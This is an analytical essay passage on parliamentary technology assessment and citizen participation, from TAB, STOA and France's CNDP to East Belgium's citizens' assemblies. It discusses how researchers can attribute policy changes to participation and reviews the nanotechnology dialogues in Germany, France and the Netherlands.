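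The European Parliament has a panel called STOA, made up of members from several of its committees. They choose the subjects, and mostly outside researchers write the studies. Like TAB, STOA is close to legislators, but its legislators cannot normally propose laws, because that is the European Commission's job. A STOA study can prepare members to amend a Commission proposal, but if there is no proposal yet, they cannot use it this way until the Commission makes one. EPTA's list of recent projects includes an EU study of sustainable urban mobility.

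The Danish Board of Technology, which made consensus conferences famous, no longer has a parliamentary mandate. It began as a statutory body in 1986, and a law of 1995 made it independent. In November 2011 the Swedish association Vetenskap & Allmänhet reported that it faced closure. On 1 February 2012 the science minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced a bill to abolish it, and the parliament passed the repeal that year. Some accounts wrongly date the loss of the mandate to 2011, when closure was only a threat. The repeal transferred the Board's assets and debts to the research ministry.

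The organisation carried on as a private foundation. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* classifies it as a corporate foundation, which in Denmark means that it earns its income from commercial activities and spends the proceeds on the common good. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it went from full to associate membership of the network in 2017, merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It still involves Danish members of parliament in many of its projects, but it must find funding for each one. It lost its statutory link despite twenty-five years of international admiration, so such links are not always permanent.

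### Consultation, public debate and commissions

Governments often publish a draft law or regulation and invite comments. This kind of consultation has a definite text, a named ministry and a closing date, and anybody can reply. But officials have settled most of the content before they publish, and most replies come from people who follow such notices for a living. Respondents also write separately, so they never hear one another's arguments.

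From 8 to 30 September 2025 the French government consulted the public on a draft decree that would, among other changes, remove underground power lines from the remit of the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the independent authority that organises public debate on large projects. The CNDP complained in an opinion of 29 September that nobody had told it of the plan. The Ministère de la Transition écologique (2025) published a summary of the replies in December, as French law requires. The government issued a decree on the subject in 2026, and the *Guide sur les dernières régressions* (2026) lists it among steps backwards in environmental law.

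The CNDP offers a stronger route because it is an independent body that ensures the participation required by law. In its annual report, the CNDP (2026) explains that everyone has a right to information and a say on projects such as nuclear plants, wind farms and high-speed railways while change is still possible. The right comes from the Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional rank. The CNDP decides whether a project needs a debate or a lighter consultation. On 1 July 2026, for example, it ordered a consultation on an aviation-fuel plant and a terminal for bulk liquids in the port of Dunkirk. It can also organise debates on general policy, as it did on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010.

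The procedure cannot stop a project. After a full debate, the sponsor must announce within three months of the official summary's publication whether it will go ahead and on what conditions. Because this duty falls on the sponsor, such as a railway company or a chemical firm, the procedure leads to a planning decision and only rarely to a law.

In the past two years politicians have repeatedly tried to limit the CNDP. A draft decree of December 2024 would have removed industrial projects from its remit, and in spring 2025 the government put a similar measure into a bill to simplify economic life. Members of the conservative Droite Républicaine proposed abolishing the CNDP, but the committee examining the bill rejected their amendment. In May 2026 the government proposed to exempt transport systems inside airports. La Croix (2025) reported during the debate on the bill that some people see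 the CNDP as a brake on new industry, while others complain that it becomes involved too late and does not alter decisions. Both criticisms could be right if the debates delay projects without changing them.

Commissions that report to a ministry or a head of government are quicker to set up and can bring scientists, churches, firms and unions together. They can also act fast. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, appointed an ethics commission on energy supply. At the end of May it recommended abandoning nuclear power within a decade, and the Bundestag voted for this a month later. But the government had chosen the members and the question, and it had already taken the oldest reactors off the grid, so the commission was advising on a decision that was partly made. A commission has no right to a written answer unless the minister promises one.

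| Route | Who chooses the subject | Who has to answer | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB (Germany) | Bundestag committees and party groups | Nobody, though the research committee must accept each report | Twelve new studies approved in June |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | The institute | Nobody | Active |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Members of the European Parliament | Nobody | Active |
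| Danish Board of Technology, now Democracy X | The foundation and its clients | Nobody | Private foundation since 2012 |
| Consultation on a draft | The ministry | The ministry, in a published summary (in France) | Routine |
| CNDP (France) | The law defines the projects, and the CNDP decides on the procedure | The project's sponsor | Active, but the government is narrowing its remit |
| Commission to a ministry | The government | Nobody, unless the government promises | Set up case by case |
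| Citizens' Dialogue (East Belgium) | Citizens' Council, partly from the parliament's proposals | Parliament and government, with reasons for each refusal | Seventh assembly's recommendations before a committee in early 2026 |

Of the national routes, only France's National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) combines an independent organiser with a legal duty to reply. The bodies with the closest ties to legislators have no duty to reply to citizens, and the body with the fullest duty to do so serves a territory the size of a town.

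### Nobody elected them

The main objection to all this is that voters can dismiss a member of parliament but not thirty people chosen by lottery. If those thirty prevail over the elected majority, everyone else's vote counts for less. The organisers who pick the witnesses and the moderator have no mandate either.

The usual answer is that participants advise and elected members decide. At the 2011 Berlin conference, the lawyer Ralph Bodle applied the same rule to scientists, arguing that they should supply data on climate engineering and leave the decision to politicians, who are accountable for it. East Belgium's decree follows this principle. Recommendations made under it are not binding, and Carnegie UK (2026) notes that carrying them out is up to the parliament and the responsible minister.

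I find no fault with the reply as far as it goes, but it invites the opposite complaint.

 

When the parliament debated the decree in 2019, the small opposition party Vivant (2019) singled out the article that lets members of parliament reject recommendations. It accepted that no one can legally oblige a parliament to adopt them, but said the article showed who wanted to keep power. Binding recommendations would override the voters' choice, but a panel whose advice parliament can ignore may waste its members' time.

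The duty to reply is a compromise between the two. Elected members keep the decision, but if they reject a recommendation, they have to do so in public and give reasons that citizens, journalists and opposition parties can attack. Those reasons may still be poor. Gebauer and colleagues could not tell whether East Belgium's politicians were just picking the recommendations they liked. José Grommes, a member from the governing party ProDG, defended the practice when the parliament discussed an assembly's advice on migration. BRF reported him as saying that politicians should explain openly where compromises are necessary, because the dialogue is not just a wish list. Mechtilde Neuens, who had taken part in the dialogue before she became a member of parliament, agreed.

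The Citizens' Council's advice is not binding, but the Council also has influence because it can put a subject in front of a committee and keep it there for a year, and committee time is scarce. East Belgium first planned one to three assemblies a year, then cut this to five per parliamentary term because the staff and the Council could not keep up with the follow-up. Lobbyists, who are not chosen by lottery, compete for the same committee time. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that participation should make the policy process as a whole more representative, and by that standard thirty residents are a useful addition to a hearing at which only firms and associations would otherwise speak. If elected members decide that citizens have too much influence, they can amend the decree, which they have already amended once.

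### Too early for parliament

There is seldom a bill about a technology while it is still new, so a public panel that meets early may find no parliamentary committee ready to listen. If the panel waits until a committee is ready, there may be little left to change.

In East Belgium, the recommendations that won full support often matched reforms already under way, such as adding inclusive education to teacher training. The citizens may have spoken at the right moment, or the politicians may have approved what they were going to do anyway, in which case the dialogue changed nothing. The final reports don't contain enough evidence to tell which.

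The institutions have tried several remedies. TAB scans for developments that may matter later, and it published 18 short profiles of them in 2024 and 2025. It has also introduced shorter studies for urgent requests. Elections still interrupt its work. It issued a single activity report for 2024 and 2025 because the Bundestag had to form a new committee after the early election of 2025.

France has begun to hold some debates before there is a project to approve. The green industry law of October 2023 allows the CNDP to organise a debate on the industrial future of a whole area. The first, on the district around Fos and Berre near Marseille, ran from 2 April to 13 July 2025. The CNDP's *Synthèse du compte rendu du débat public* (2026) explains that people in earlier consultations kept asking about the overall plan and the combined effects of many projects, questions that could not be answered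 in a debate on a single factory. The organisers also wanted to finish well before the 2026 municipal elections.

Even a prompt reply can take more than a year. East Belgium's sixth assembly submitted its recommendations on teaching emotional skills in schools on 19 November 2024, and the full parliament adopted the final report on 30 March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*. Sixteen months is tolerable for a school curriculum but would be a long wait for advice on AI agents, which may work quite differently by the time parliament responds.

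One advantage of a standing body is that it can return to a subject. Carnegie UK reports that an East Belgian assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, that a later group argued for a total ban, and that a total ban took effect in 2025. It presents the ban as a result of the dialogue. The citizens did propose restrictions early, but Belgium's French-speaking schools also banned phones in 2025, so East Belgium might have done the same without the assembly.

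## How can anyone tell whether participation changed a technology?

It is unclear whether East Belgium's citizens' assemblies led to its school smartphone ban, because nobody can observe what the parliament would have done if the assemblies had never met. Researchers call this the attribution problem, and it applies to every claim that participation changed something.

*The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023) defines the impact of participation on policy as the degree to which it brings about a change that would not otherwise have occurred, or obstructs one that would have. Obstruction is easy to miss. If a panel's objections lead a ministry to quietly drop a plan, there may be no record of the panel's influence.

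### Four outcomes

People who say that a dialogue "had an impact" may mean that participants learned something, that officials took notice, that a decision changed, or that the technology itself changed. Each of these is harder to show than the one before.

Learning is the easiest effect to measure because organisers can question the same people before and after. Researchers can also measure it with experiments. In Oregon, a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for the other voters. In a chapter of the volume by Jacquet and colleagues, John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch report survey experiments that measured the effect of these statements by comparing how people who had seen one and a control group who had not answered questions on 39 claims about the measures.

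Researchers can't test by experiment whether ministers took notice, so they look for evidence in speeches, parliamentary questions and written replies. But these come from people who want to appear attentive. A minister may thank a panel without having read its report, and a civil servant may use one of its ideas without saying where it came from. Officials may also take notice without acting. In the same volume, Jayne Carrick and Stephen Elstub describe Climate Assembly UK, a national mini-public on cutting carbon emissions. The media covered it widely and it seems to have affected discussions among politicians in Parliament, but the government remained slow to act on its recommendations.

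Reading the law is enough to tell whether a decision matches a recommendation. It is harder to tell whether the recommendation caused the decision, because ministries also hear from firms, scientists, campaigners, party colleagues and foreign governments, several of whom may have asked for the same thing.

A change in a technology is even harder to attribute to participation. Firms, investors, engineers and customers, many of them abroad, all influence how a law affects a device. A rule may take years to affect a product, which would have changed in that time anyway. A company that makes its delivery drones quieter may be responding to a citizens' panel in one country, a noise limit in a larger one, or complaints from customers. A researcher would usually have to show that the panel changed a decision and, separately, that the decision changed the drone. If each step is only fairly likely,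 it is less likely that both happened.

An engineer who hears a panel's criticism may alter a design the following week without any minister's involvement. A dialogue therefore doesn't always pass through the four outcomes in order, and a researcher who looks only at laws could miss an effect in the laboratory.

### The TAMI typology

Technology assessment offices had a practical reason to care about these questions, because most of them are publicly funded. In 2002 and 2003 several of them, including the Danish Board of Technology and the British and Swiss offices, joined TAMI, a project funded by the European Commission, according to ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe. Between Method and Impact (TAMI)*. In the project's book, Europäische Akademie (2004), the participants define impact as any change in the knowledge, opinions or actions of the relevant people in a debate about technology.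 They cross these three kinds of impact with three aspects of the issue, which gives nine boxes. The table describes them in simpler words.

| Aspect of the issue | Knowledge | Attitudes | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | People see the technical options and their likely consequences | The subject enters political or public debate | Government orders more research or sets new aims |
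| Society | People see who disagrees and why | Opponents rethink their positions, build trust or escape a deadlock | Authorities try new ways of deciding or open a wider debate |
| Policy | People see which aims are realistic and how existing policies perform | Politicians consider more options, and the parties accept the process as fair | Politicians rule out options, pass a law or put an innovation into use |

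TAMI's participants chose "impact" over two looser words. "Success" depends on what somebody expected, so an office that merely survives in a difficult environment can call itself successful. "Resonance" covers any visible reaction, such as a mention in a newspaper. A study that a member of parliament quotes in a debate has resonance, but it has an impact only if it changes what somebody knows, thinks or does.

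They considered it naive to expect to trace one study's findings all the way to a decision, because a study is only one of many sources and politicians select from it according to their interests and opportunities. The few earlier investigations, which relied on interviews with assessors and their clients, had found that policymakers seldom use a study as a guideline for action. More often it changes how they see a problem, for instance by drawing their attention to side effects. Such influence can be important, but it is spread over years and many decisions, and the politician may no longer remember its source.

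The typology is useful mainly because it makes people specify their claims. An organiser who wanted rival groups to talk to each other should not be judged by whether a new law followed. But the typology classifies impacts without proving that any occurred. Its 21 roles for technology assessment came from practitioners' own experience and existing case studies, and with nine boxes available, an office that failed to influence a law can nearly always claim to have raised awareness. The matrix also largely leaves out changes to technology itself, since only one of the 21 roles, the implementation of innovations, comes close to describing them.

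Technology assessment offices report what they can count. In its EPTA profile, the Austrian technology assessment institute lists publications, conference talks, research grants and media coverage as measures of success, and admits that political impact is harder to measure. Officials have treated RRI in much the same way, for example with the indicators of the EU's MoRRI project, covered in a chapter of *Assessment of Responsible Innovation* (Yaghmaei and van de Poel, 2021).

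### Thirty out of fifty

Suppose a transport ministry asks a citizens' panel for advice on delivery drones. The panel makes 50 recommendations, and a year later the ministry's new rules include 30 of them. The ministry announces that it has adopted 60 per cent of what the citizens proposed. This figure is the *uptake*, the share of recommendations that a decision-maker adopts, whatever its reason.

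A researcher then obtains the plan that the ministry wrote before the panel first met. It already contains 25 of the 30 adopted measures, such as a register of drones and a ban on flights near airports. The ministry had not planned the other five, which include a night-time curfew and a ban on filming private gardens. So the uptake is 60 per cent, but the panel may have influenced the adoption of only 5 of its 50 recommendations, or 10 per cent.

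The panel's share might be smaller than 10 per cent if, for example, the pilots' union demanded the curfew in the same month. It could also be larger, because governments abandon many of their plans. If the finance ministry wanted to cancel the drone register to save money, and the transport minister kept it by pointing to the citizens' support, the panel made a difference to a measure that the calculation excludes. Officials might also have put a measure in the plan because they knew that a panel was about to ask for it.

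A large overlap between the plan and the recommendations can also mean that the ministry influenced the panel. The ministry probably briefed the panel, and citizens who have spent two weekends hearing officials explain what is feasible may well recommend what the officials intended to do.

Percentages also give every recommendation equal weight. If the drone companies had planned to deliver mainly at night, the curfew could change the technology more than the other 49 recommendations combined. I suspect it is more common for a panel to score highly with requests for leaflets, websites and further research, which do little to change the technology.

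Julien Vrydagh, also writing in Jacquet and colleagues, applied this kind of comparison to the Ouderpanel ("parents' panel"), a Belgian mini-public. He argues that researchers should compare decisions made after a panel with the positions policymakers held before it. Relatively few decisions matched the panel's report, policymakers were more likely to take up ideas that fitted their own agenda, and there was little sign that the participants had produced alternative perspectives. Vrydagh reads these three findings together as signs that policymakers used the panel for their own ends. Low agreement alone would not support that conclusion, since a ministry may also reject ideas that are impractical or outside its powers.

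Gebauer and colleagues did something similar in East Belgium, counting separately the recommendations that were already in place. But a government can plan a measure long before putting it in place, and such plans are often confidential or unwritten. The simplest remedy would be for the ministry to publish its intentions before the panel meets. This would take little effort, but the ministry could then no longer present its own plans as the citizens' ideas.

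### Following one recommendation

Researchers can compare recommendations with earlier plans to identify those worth investigating. Process tracing, a method historians and political scientists use to explain single cases, can then help establish where a measure came from. Researchers list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and search drafts, minutes, letters and interviews for it.

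Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. The drone curfew, for example, might have come from the panel or the pilots' union. If the curfew appears in a draft from before the panel met, the panel cannot have introduced it. If it first appears a week after the panel's report, the panel may be the source, but so may the union if it wrote to the ministry at about the same time.

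Stronger evidence would be hard to explain if the panel had made no difference. One example is an internal minute, never meant for publication, in which an official proposes the curfew and gives the panel's reasons. An odd detail can also help. If the panel asked for a curfew from 8.30 p.m. because small children are asleep by then, the union asked for 10 p.m., and the draft sets it at 8.30, the official was probably working from the panel's report.

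Researchers can fill gaps in the documents by interviewing decision-makers, as Simon Joss did with Danish members of parliament, though politicians may overstate how much they listen to citizens or how independently they think. Participants are useful sources too. After Dakota County in the United States drew up its land-use plan, it reconvened a jury of 24 citizens, who voted on whether the plan properly reflected their recommendations. The vote is good evidence of whether officials understood the jurors, but it doesn't show what the county would have done without them.

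To trace the curfew's effect on the drones themselves, a researcher would also have to investigate the companies that make them. The researcher would need to know when engineers began to change the design, what reasons they recorded, and whether the same company sold the same drones in countries without a curfew. Companies have less reason than ministries to open their files, and freedom-of-information laws usually do not oblige them to.

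### What the comparative studies found

The largest collection of mini-publics is the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). It covers 289 cases between 1986 and October 2019, 282 of them in OECD member countries. In each, a public authority commissioned a group of citizens, chosen at least partly by lot, to deliberate for at least a day. Claudia Chwalisz, who coordinated the study, could find data on implementation for only 55 cases. The authority implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these, all of them in 36 per cent, and none in 11 per cent.

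These figures suggest that authorities do not routinely ignore citizens' panels, but they do not show whether the panels changed what authorities did, because they do not separate what an authority had already planned from what it had not. Chwalisz calls for research on whether authorities accept only proposals that are cheap or fit their existing agenda. The counting is also uncertain. She reports that Melbourne's council accepted 10 of the 11 recommendations of a panel on its ten-year budget (91 per cent), but elsewhere in the chapter she says it accepted 95 per cent of the panel's proposals. The council may have accepted part of the remaining recommendation, but the percentage can depend on what one counts as a proposal.

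In one of her cases, Chwalisz looks at the effects of decisions as well as the decisions themselves. In 2014 a jury of 47 citizens in South Australia recommended measures to make roads safer for cyclists and drivers. Chwalisz credits their recommendations with helping to reduce fatal and serious injuries by 28 per cent from their high in 2012. This is hard to accept as it stands, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. Part of the decline may also have come before the jury met. A comparison with other Australian states over the same years would be far more persuasive.

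Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, examined individual proposals from 39 participatory processes that local authorities in 25 Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. They took up to 20 proposals from each process. The sample included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money, as well as strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations, so the study is not limited to mini-publics. In 2014 they used official documents, media reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to 611 proposals. They excluded 40 because important witnesses contradicted each other, which left 571.

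The municipalities had fully implemented about 36 per cent of the proposals, rejected or abandoned about 32 per cent, and changed or only partly carried out another 32 per cent. The changed or partly implemented proposals varied widely. They included a programme that a town had started and then dropped, and an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but that took place only at weekends.

The team then used a statistical model to estimate how features of a proposal and of the process behind it affected its chance of full implementation. The table gives the main results.

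| Feature | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants support the proposal | 17% | 46% |
| The proposal challenges existing policy or practice | 42% | 26% |
| The proposal is expensive | 49% | 24% |
| Outside money is available | 31% | 49% |
| The process is a participatory budget | 30% | 51% |
| The process has facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 24% | 45% |

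The town's size, wealth and previous experience of participation made no significant difference. The authorities mostly carried out proposals that were affordable and that they already liked. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. In the drone example, such proposals would be among the 25 measures the ministry had already planned.

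The study does not measure the panel's own five, and by its own account it followed what happened to proposals, not the net effect of participation. I also have a doubt about the most powerful factor, internal support, because the interviews took place three to seven years after the processes, when an official may remember having favoured a proposal that turned out well. Still, the pattern also holds for cost and outside funding, which officials are less likely to misremember in their own favour. And 17 per cent of proposals without full internal support could be expected to be fully implemented, so the authorities did not ignore everything they disliked. Process tracing would have the best chance of finding real influence among these proposals.

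Participatory budgeting did better than the other designs, probably because towns had set the money aside in advance and, in many cases, residents monitored the spending. This fits the argument that participation should be strongly linked to a decision. Another possible explanation is that towns willing to give up control of some money were already more willing to listen.

Literature reviews by Vincent Jacquet and Ramon van der Does help explain why so few studies are of this kind. Drawing on these reviews, Jacquet and colleagues observe that social scientists have studied extensively what happens inside participatory exercises and how they affect participants, but know much less about their effects on policy and the wider public. Early researchers wanted to refute the claim that ordinary people cannot handle complex questions, so they measured what participants understood and whether they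 changed their minds. This was the right outcome to study for that purpose, and also the easiest of the four.

The same volume includes two larger comparisons. Nicolas Jager combined published case studies of participation in environmental decisions and found that it can improve both the environmental quality of policies and people's acceptance of them, mostly where participants really deliberated and had influence. Thamy Pogrebinschi and Fátima Ávila-Acosta surveyed thousands of participatory innovations in Latin America. Most produced some output that fitted their aims, such as a set of recommendations, but few led to a change in the law.

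### Which cases enter the record

All these figures depend on which exercises took place and which of them left enough evidence to study. An authority chooses whether to hold a panel, on what subject and with what question. Uptake will be high if it prefers subjects on which it has already decided to act. If it also avoids subjects on which it does not intend to give way, the panels most likely to fail are never held.

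Among the participation exercises that take place, successful ones are easier to find. Much of the OECD's information came from members of Democracy R&D, a network of people and organisations that run, study and promote citizens' panels. These members know more about the panels than anyone else, but a firm that organises citizens' juries for a living has little reason to keep careful records of forgotten ones. The OECD also included only cases linked to public decision-making, which excluded panels that had no one to report to. That rule is sensible for a study of good practice, but it means the results cannot be compared with those of weak RRI.

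The published figure of 76 per cent comes from the 55 authorities with data, about 42 of which had implemented more than half of the recommendations. The share for the whole collection would be 15 per cent if none of the other 227 authorities in member countries had done so, and 95 per cent if all of them had. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. The 55 authorities are only a fifth of the cases, and probably not typical of the rest.

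The Spanish researchers tried harder to avoid this problem. They drew their cases at random from lists and replaced a town only if it refused to cooperate, as nine did. They still think they missed some of the worst processes, which left no documents, and that relying on municipal staff may have made the results look better.

Scholars contribute to the bias as well, because many who study participation also campaign for it, as Jacquet and colleagues acknowledge. In an essay in *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (Curato 2022), Lucy Parry argues that researchers can learn from failures what such exercises are for and how they fit into politics. Failure can be a matter of opinion, though. Parry and Selen Ercan studied five mini-publics in South Australia and found that an exercise could succeed in stimulating public debate but fail to change policy.

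Repeating a panel is not reliable evidence of its influence either. Many authorities that held one panel went on to hold others, which Chwalisz takes as a sign that they valued the citizens' advice. That may be so, but an official may also value a panel because it fills a gap in a programme or makes the ministry look good. Alice Mazeaud and Guillaume Gourgues, who studied participation in France for ten years, found that it keeps spreading even though it often has little discernible effect on policy, which they attribute to the incentives of politicians and bureaucrats.

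### How little of this concerns technology

In *Key trends*, a chapter of the OECD's study, Ieva Česnulaitytė sorted the 282 cases in member countries by subject. The most common subjects were urban planning (43 cases), health (32), the environment (29), and strategic planning and infrastructure (26 each). Technology was not among the top five, so it was the main subject of at most 26 cases, or 9 per cent. It was a frequent subject between 1995 and 2005 and has declined since, although it remains one of the most common at national level, where there were only 43 cases. Nobody has published a separate implementation rate for the technology cases.

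The Spanish proposals that Font and colleagues describe are even less like proposals about new technologies. They include rebuilding a castle, creating a walking trail and paving a road. A town council knows how to pave a road, can do it within a year, and can check that the work was done. A panel on a new technology may instead ask a government to redirect research, and any result may appear ten years later in a laboratory whose staff have never heard of the panel.

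Some of the Spanish findings probably apply to emerging technologies too. A research ministry that has promised its industry a leading position in some technology is likely to treat a recommendation to slow down as expensive and unwelcome. The finding on challenges to existing practice is harder to apply, because a very new technology may have no existing practice to challenge. Citizens might then have more influence, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, but the researcher would have no earlier plan to compare the outcome with.

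The other obstacle is the small number of cases. Brazil has many cities, some with participatory budgeting and some without, so Paolo Spada could estimate its effect on their spending over the years. A country usually decides only once whether to fund a new field of research or permit a new kind of crop, so no one can observe what the same country would have decided without a citizen panel. To find out whether citizens affected such a decision, researchers have to reconstruct how it was made from the plans, drafts and budgets of the time.

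## What did the public dialogues on nanotechnology change?

Nanotechnology suits such a reconstruction because governments, funders and companies tried RRI there earlier and more widely than elsewhere, and because Germany, France and the Netherlands held national dialogues at about the same time. Nanotechnology is the observation and manipulation of matter at 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some substances behave differently at that size. Silver particles, for example, acquire optical, electrical and thermal properties that manufacturers use in consumer goods, but tests on ordinary silver may not show how the particles affect people or rivers.

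In *Converging in dialogue?*, Franz Seifert observes that advocates and critics of nanotechnology both called for public dialogue. They probably wanted it for different reasons. In his research plan, published by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), Seifert supposes that there were two loose coalitions. One mainly wanted to promote the technology, while the other, which had much less influence, pursued ethical aims and pushed governments towards dialogue.

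| | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | NanoKommission | National public debate | Nanopodium |
| Dates | 2006 to 2011 | 15 October 2009 to 24 February 2010 | March 2009 to January 2011 |
| Commissioner | Environment ministry | Several ministries, through the CNDP | Government, through an independent committee |
| Participants | About 20 stakeholders, with over 300 experts in working groups | Anyone; 3,000 to 4,000 people came or wrote in | Anyone, through 35 funded projects |
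| Conduct | Cooperative, mostly behind closed doors | Opponents disrupted the public meetings | Mainly information, with some workshops and debates |
| Output | Two reports with recommendations | A record of arguments | A final report, mostly on public knowledge and opinion |
| Official reply | Further expert dialogues until 2022 | Two promises after two years, neither kept | Government used only the committee's summary reports |

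### Germany: two reports and a long conversation

The German environment ministry set up the NanoKommission to bring together firms, scientists, trade unions, and environmental and consumer organisations. According to the ministry's *The NanoDialogue*, the commission was meant to promote the responsible use of nanotechnologies by supporting discussion of their opportunities and risks. In 2008 its members agreed on five voluntary principles for companies, which included making clear who is responsible for safety, publishing relevant information and talking to interested groups. According to the ministry's *Second NanoDialogue 2009 to 2011* (2011), the commission met eight times in its second phase and looked at how nanomaterials could help to protect the environment, save resources and improve health.

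The NanoKommission came closer to strong RRI than most dialogues of its time because it reported to a ministry. But it advised on nanomaterials in general rather than on a particular bill or budget, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a successful recommendation.

The dialogue's clearest effect was on its participants. *Trust as Glue in Nanotechnology Governance Networks* follows three episodes from the dialogue in which groups that normally oppose one another came to trust each other and to feel jointly responsible. The study also warns that such talks can limit what participants may say or even think. The two effects may well be connected, because a campaigner who has spent three years building a relationship with a chemical company risks that relationship by demanding a ban on the company's product.

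The ministry evidently valued the dialogue. Ökopol's *Nanodialogue* describes two further series of four expert dialogues between 2011 and 2015, and a conference in June 2016 at which more than 300 people celebrated ten years of work. But Germany never introduced a compulsory national register of nanomaterials, which would have gone well beyond the commission's voluntary principles.

Ordinary citizens had little part in any of this. Haslinger (2013), in *Nano*, surveyed governance through dialogue in the German-speaking countries and found mostly closed meetings between experts and decision-makers. The only national exception she describes is Switzerland's *publifocus*, a series of discussion events with citizens whose results, she says, directly influenced policy. As with the delivery drones, one would want to compare those results with what the Swiss government had planned beforehand.

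### France: a debate that opponents refused to join

The French dispute began in Grenoble. Between 2002 and 2005 local authorities and the Atomic Energy Commission put 193 million euros into Minatec, a large centre for nanotechnology research, without first holding a public debate. In 2004 a small activist group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre (PMO, roughly "parts and labour") began publishing pamphlets against it. They attacked the way a few officials and scientists had made the decision, and saw the centre as a continuation of the city's long history of military research.

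The authorities commissioned a report on how to involve the public. According to the Fondazione Bassetti, officials ignored the report's recommendations and did not seriously engage in the public meetings that the non-profit VivAgora then ran. Activists accused VivAgora and the social scientists of trying to win public acceptance for decisions that officials had already made.

The national debate took this conflict around the country. The CNDP invited organisations to publish short statements, and 51 did. It also scheduled 17 meetings in large cities. The first one or two meetings were calm, but PMO's supporters disrupted the rest with noise and theatrical gestures, and the organisers had to cancel meetings in five cities. PMO, whose slogan was "Participer, c'est accepter" (to take part is to accept), did not register as an official participant but used the debate to spread its message through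 banners, counter-meetings and websites.

PMO was largely right about the timing. Minatec had been open for more than three years, and the government had already made its main research decisions. A debate at that point could hardly settle whether France should have made them. The disruption also silenced people who had come to criticise nanotechnology, and the press wrote more about the protests than about their arguments. Two years later, the government announced two modest measures, a permanent website for information and another for dialogue, but carried out neither.

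### Did the debate produce the French register?

Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of nanomaterials in France have had to declare the quantities and uses to the state every year. Parliament created this duty in an environmental law of 12 July 2010, less than five months after the debate closed, and a decree of February 2012 set out the details. Judging by these dates, the register could be the debate's main achievement.

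The government had already planned the register before it consulted the public. The law of 3 August 2009, enacted ten weeks before the first meeting, set the goal of a compulsory declaration within two years. The same article called for a national debate on nanotechnology by the end of 2009. Both ideas came out of the *Grenelle de l'environnement*, a large negotiation on environmental policy that the government held in 2007 with employers, trade unions, local authorities and environmental organisations.

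The debate may still have helped, by discouraging ministers from dropping the plan under pressure from industry or by influencing what the decree requires of companies. Ministry papers from the time might show whether it did.

The *Grenelle* can more plausibly be credited with the register. It was an organised dialogue among stakeholders, and the government turned its conclusions into bills, which is close to what Coenen and Grunwald later proposed. Nanotechnology was a minor item on its agenda, and a newly elected president had promised results, so the case does not prove that such links generally work. It does suggest that a dialogue's connection to legislation can matter more than its tone, since France passed a binding law despite a chaotic debate, while Germany's years of friendly talks led to voluntary principles.

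Voluntary rules led to considerably less reporting than binding ones. Britain, the United States and Australia all asked companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily, and few did. Even France's mandatory register has gaps, because some firms import raw materials from Asia or Africa without knowing whether they contain nanoparticles.

### The Netherlands: thirty-five projects and one report

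Critics had accused the Dutch government of ignoring the results of a dialogue on nuclear energy in the 1980s and of tilting a later one on biotechnology in favour of genetically modified food. In 2006 it promised that this time citizens' views would be "used to shape R&D trajectories and risk evaluations", according to the policy document quoted in Krabbenborg's *A democratic inquiry launched and lost*. It made the promise partly because it thought society would accept nanotechnology only if citizens had this influence.

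The government split the subject between a sounding board and a public dialogue. The sounding board, made up of industry, scientists and environmental organisations, dealt with risks such as the toxicity of particles. The dialogue was meant to identify the ethical and social questions that no existing institution had taken up, such as whether nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Ministers handed the dialogue to an independent committee of nine to avoid another accusation of bias.

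Lotte Krabbenborg interviewed policymakers, sat in on four of the committee's meetings and ran one of the funded projects. She therefore had a stake in the events she studied, but much of her evidence comes from the committee's own forms and reports. The committee received about 120 proposals and funded 35. It wanted projects that covered its five themes, such as food and health or safety and privacy, and that reached as many people as possible.

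The committee encouraged campaign groups to apply for funding but turned down their first proposals, mainly because they did not present a balanced view of benefits and drawbacks. One environmental organisation, worried about nanoparticles in cosmetics, wanted naked women to carry the products to the parliament building in The Hague. The committee preferred reasoned discussion to heated debate. It later gave campaign groups guidance on improving their proposals, and some of them won funding in the second round. Women in Europe for a Common Future, for example, made a website where retailers, toxicologists and campaigners explained their dilemmas over nanomaterials in children's products.

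Krabbenborg shows step by step how the ethical questions disappeared:

1. The committee planned to inform the public first and hold the dialogue afterwards. It then decided that people still knew too little, and information became the priority.
2. Every two months, project leaders had to report on their work. Three questions concerned management and three concerned the size of the audience and the media coverage. Only one asked about findings.
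3. The committee wrote its official reports from these forms. Some projects had raised ethical issues, but the forms had captured little of them.
4. The government had decided in advance to use only the committee's summary reports, so it did not see the rest.

Krabbenborg's own workshops, for instance, discussed how new diagnostic devices might change the responsibilities of doctors, patients and insurers. Another project used *Gattaca*, a film about genetic enhancement, to start a conversation between people of different religions. But the committee's final report of 2011 concluded that Dutch citizens' knowledge of nanotechnology had increased by ten per cent in a year, that they saw both opportunities and risks, and that they cared more about transparent information than about precaution. A research ministry can do very little with these conclusions. The report's title, *Responsibly onwards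 with nanotechnology*, also presupposed that the country would continue with nanotechnology.

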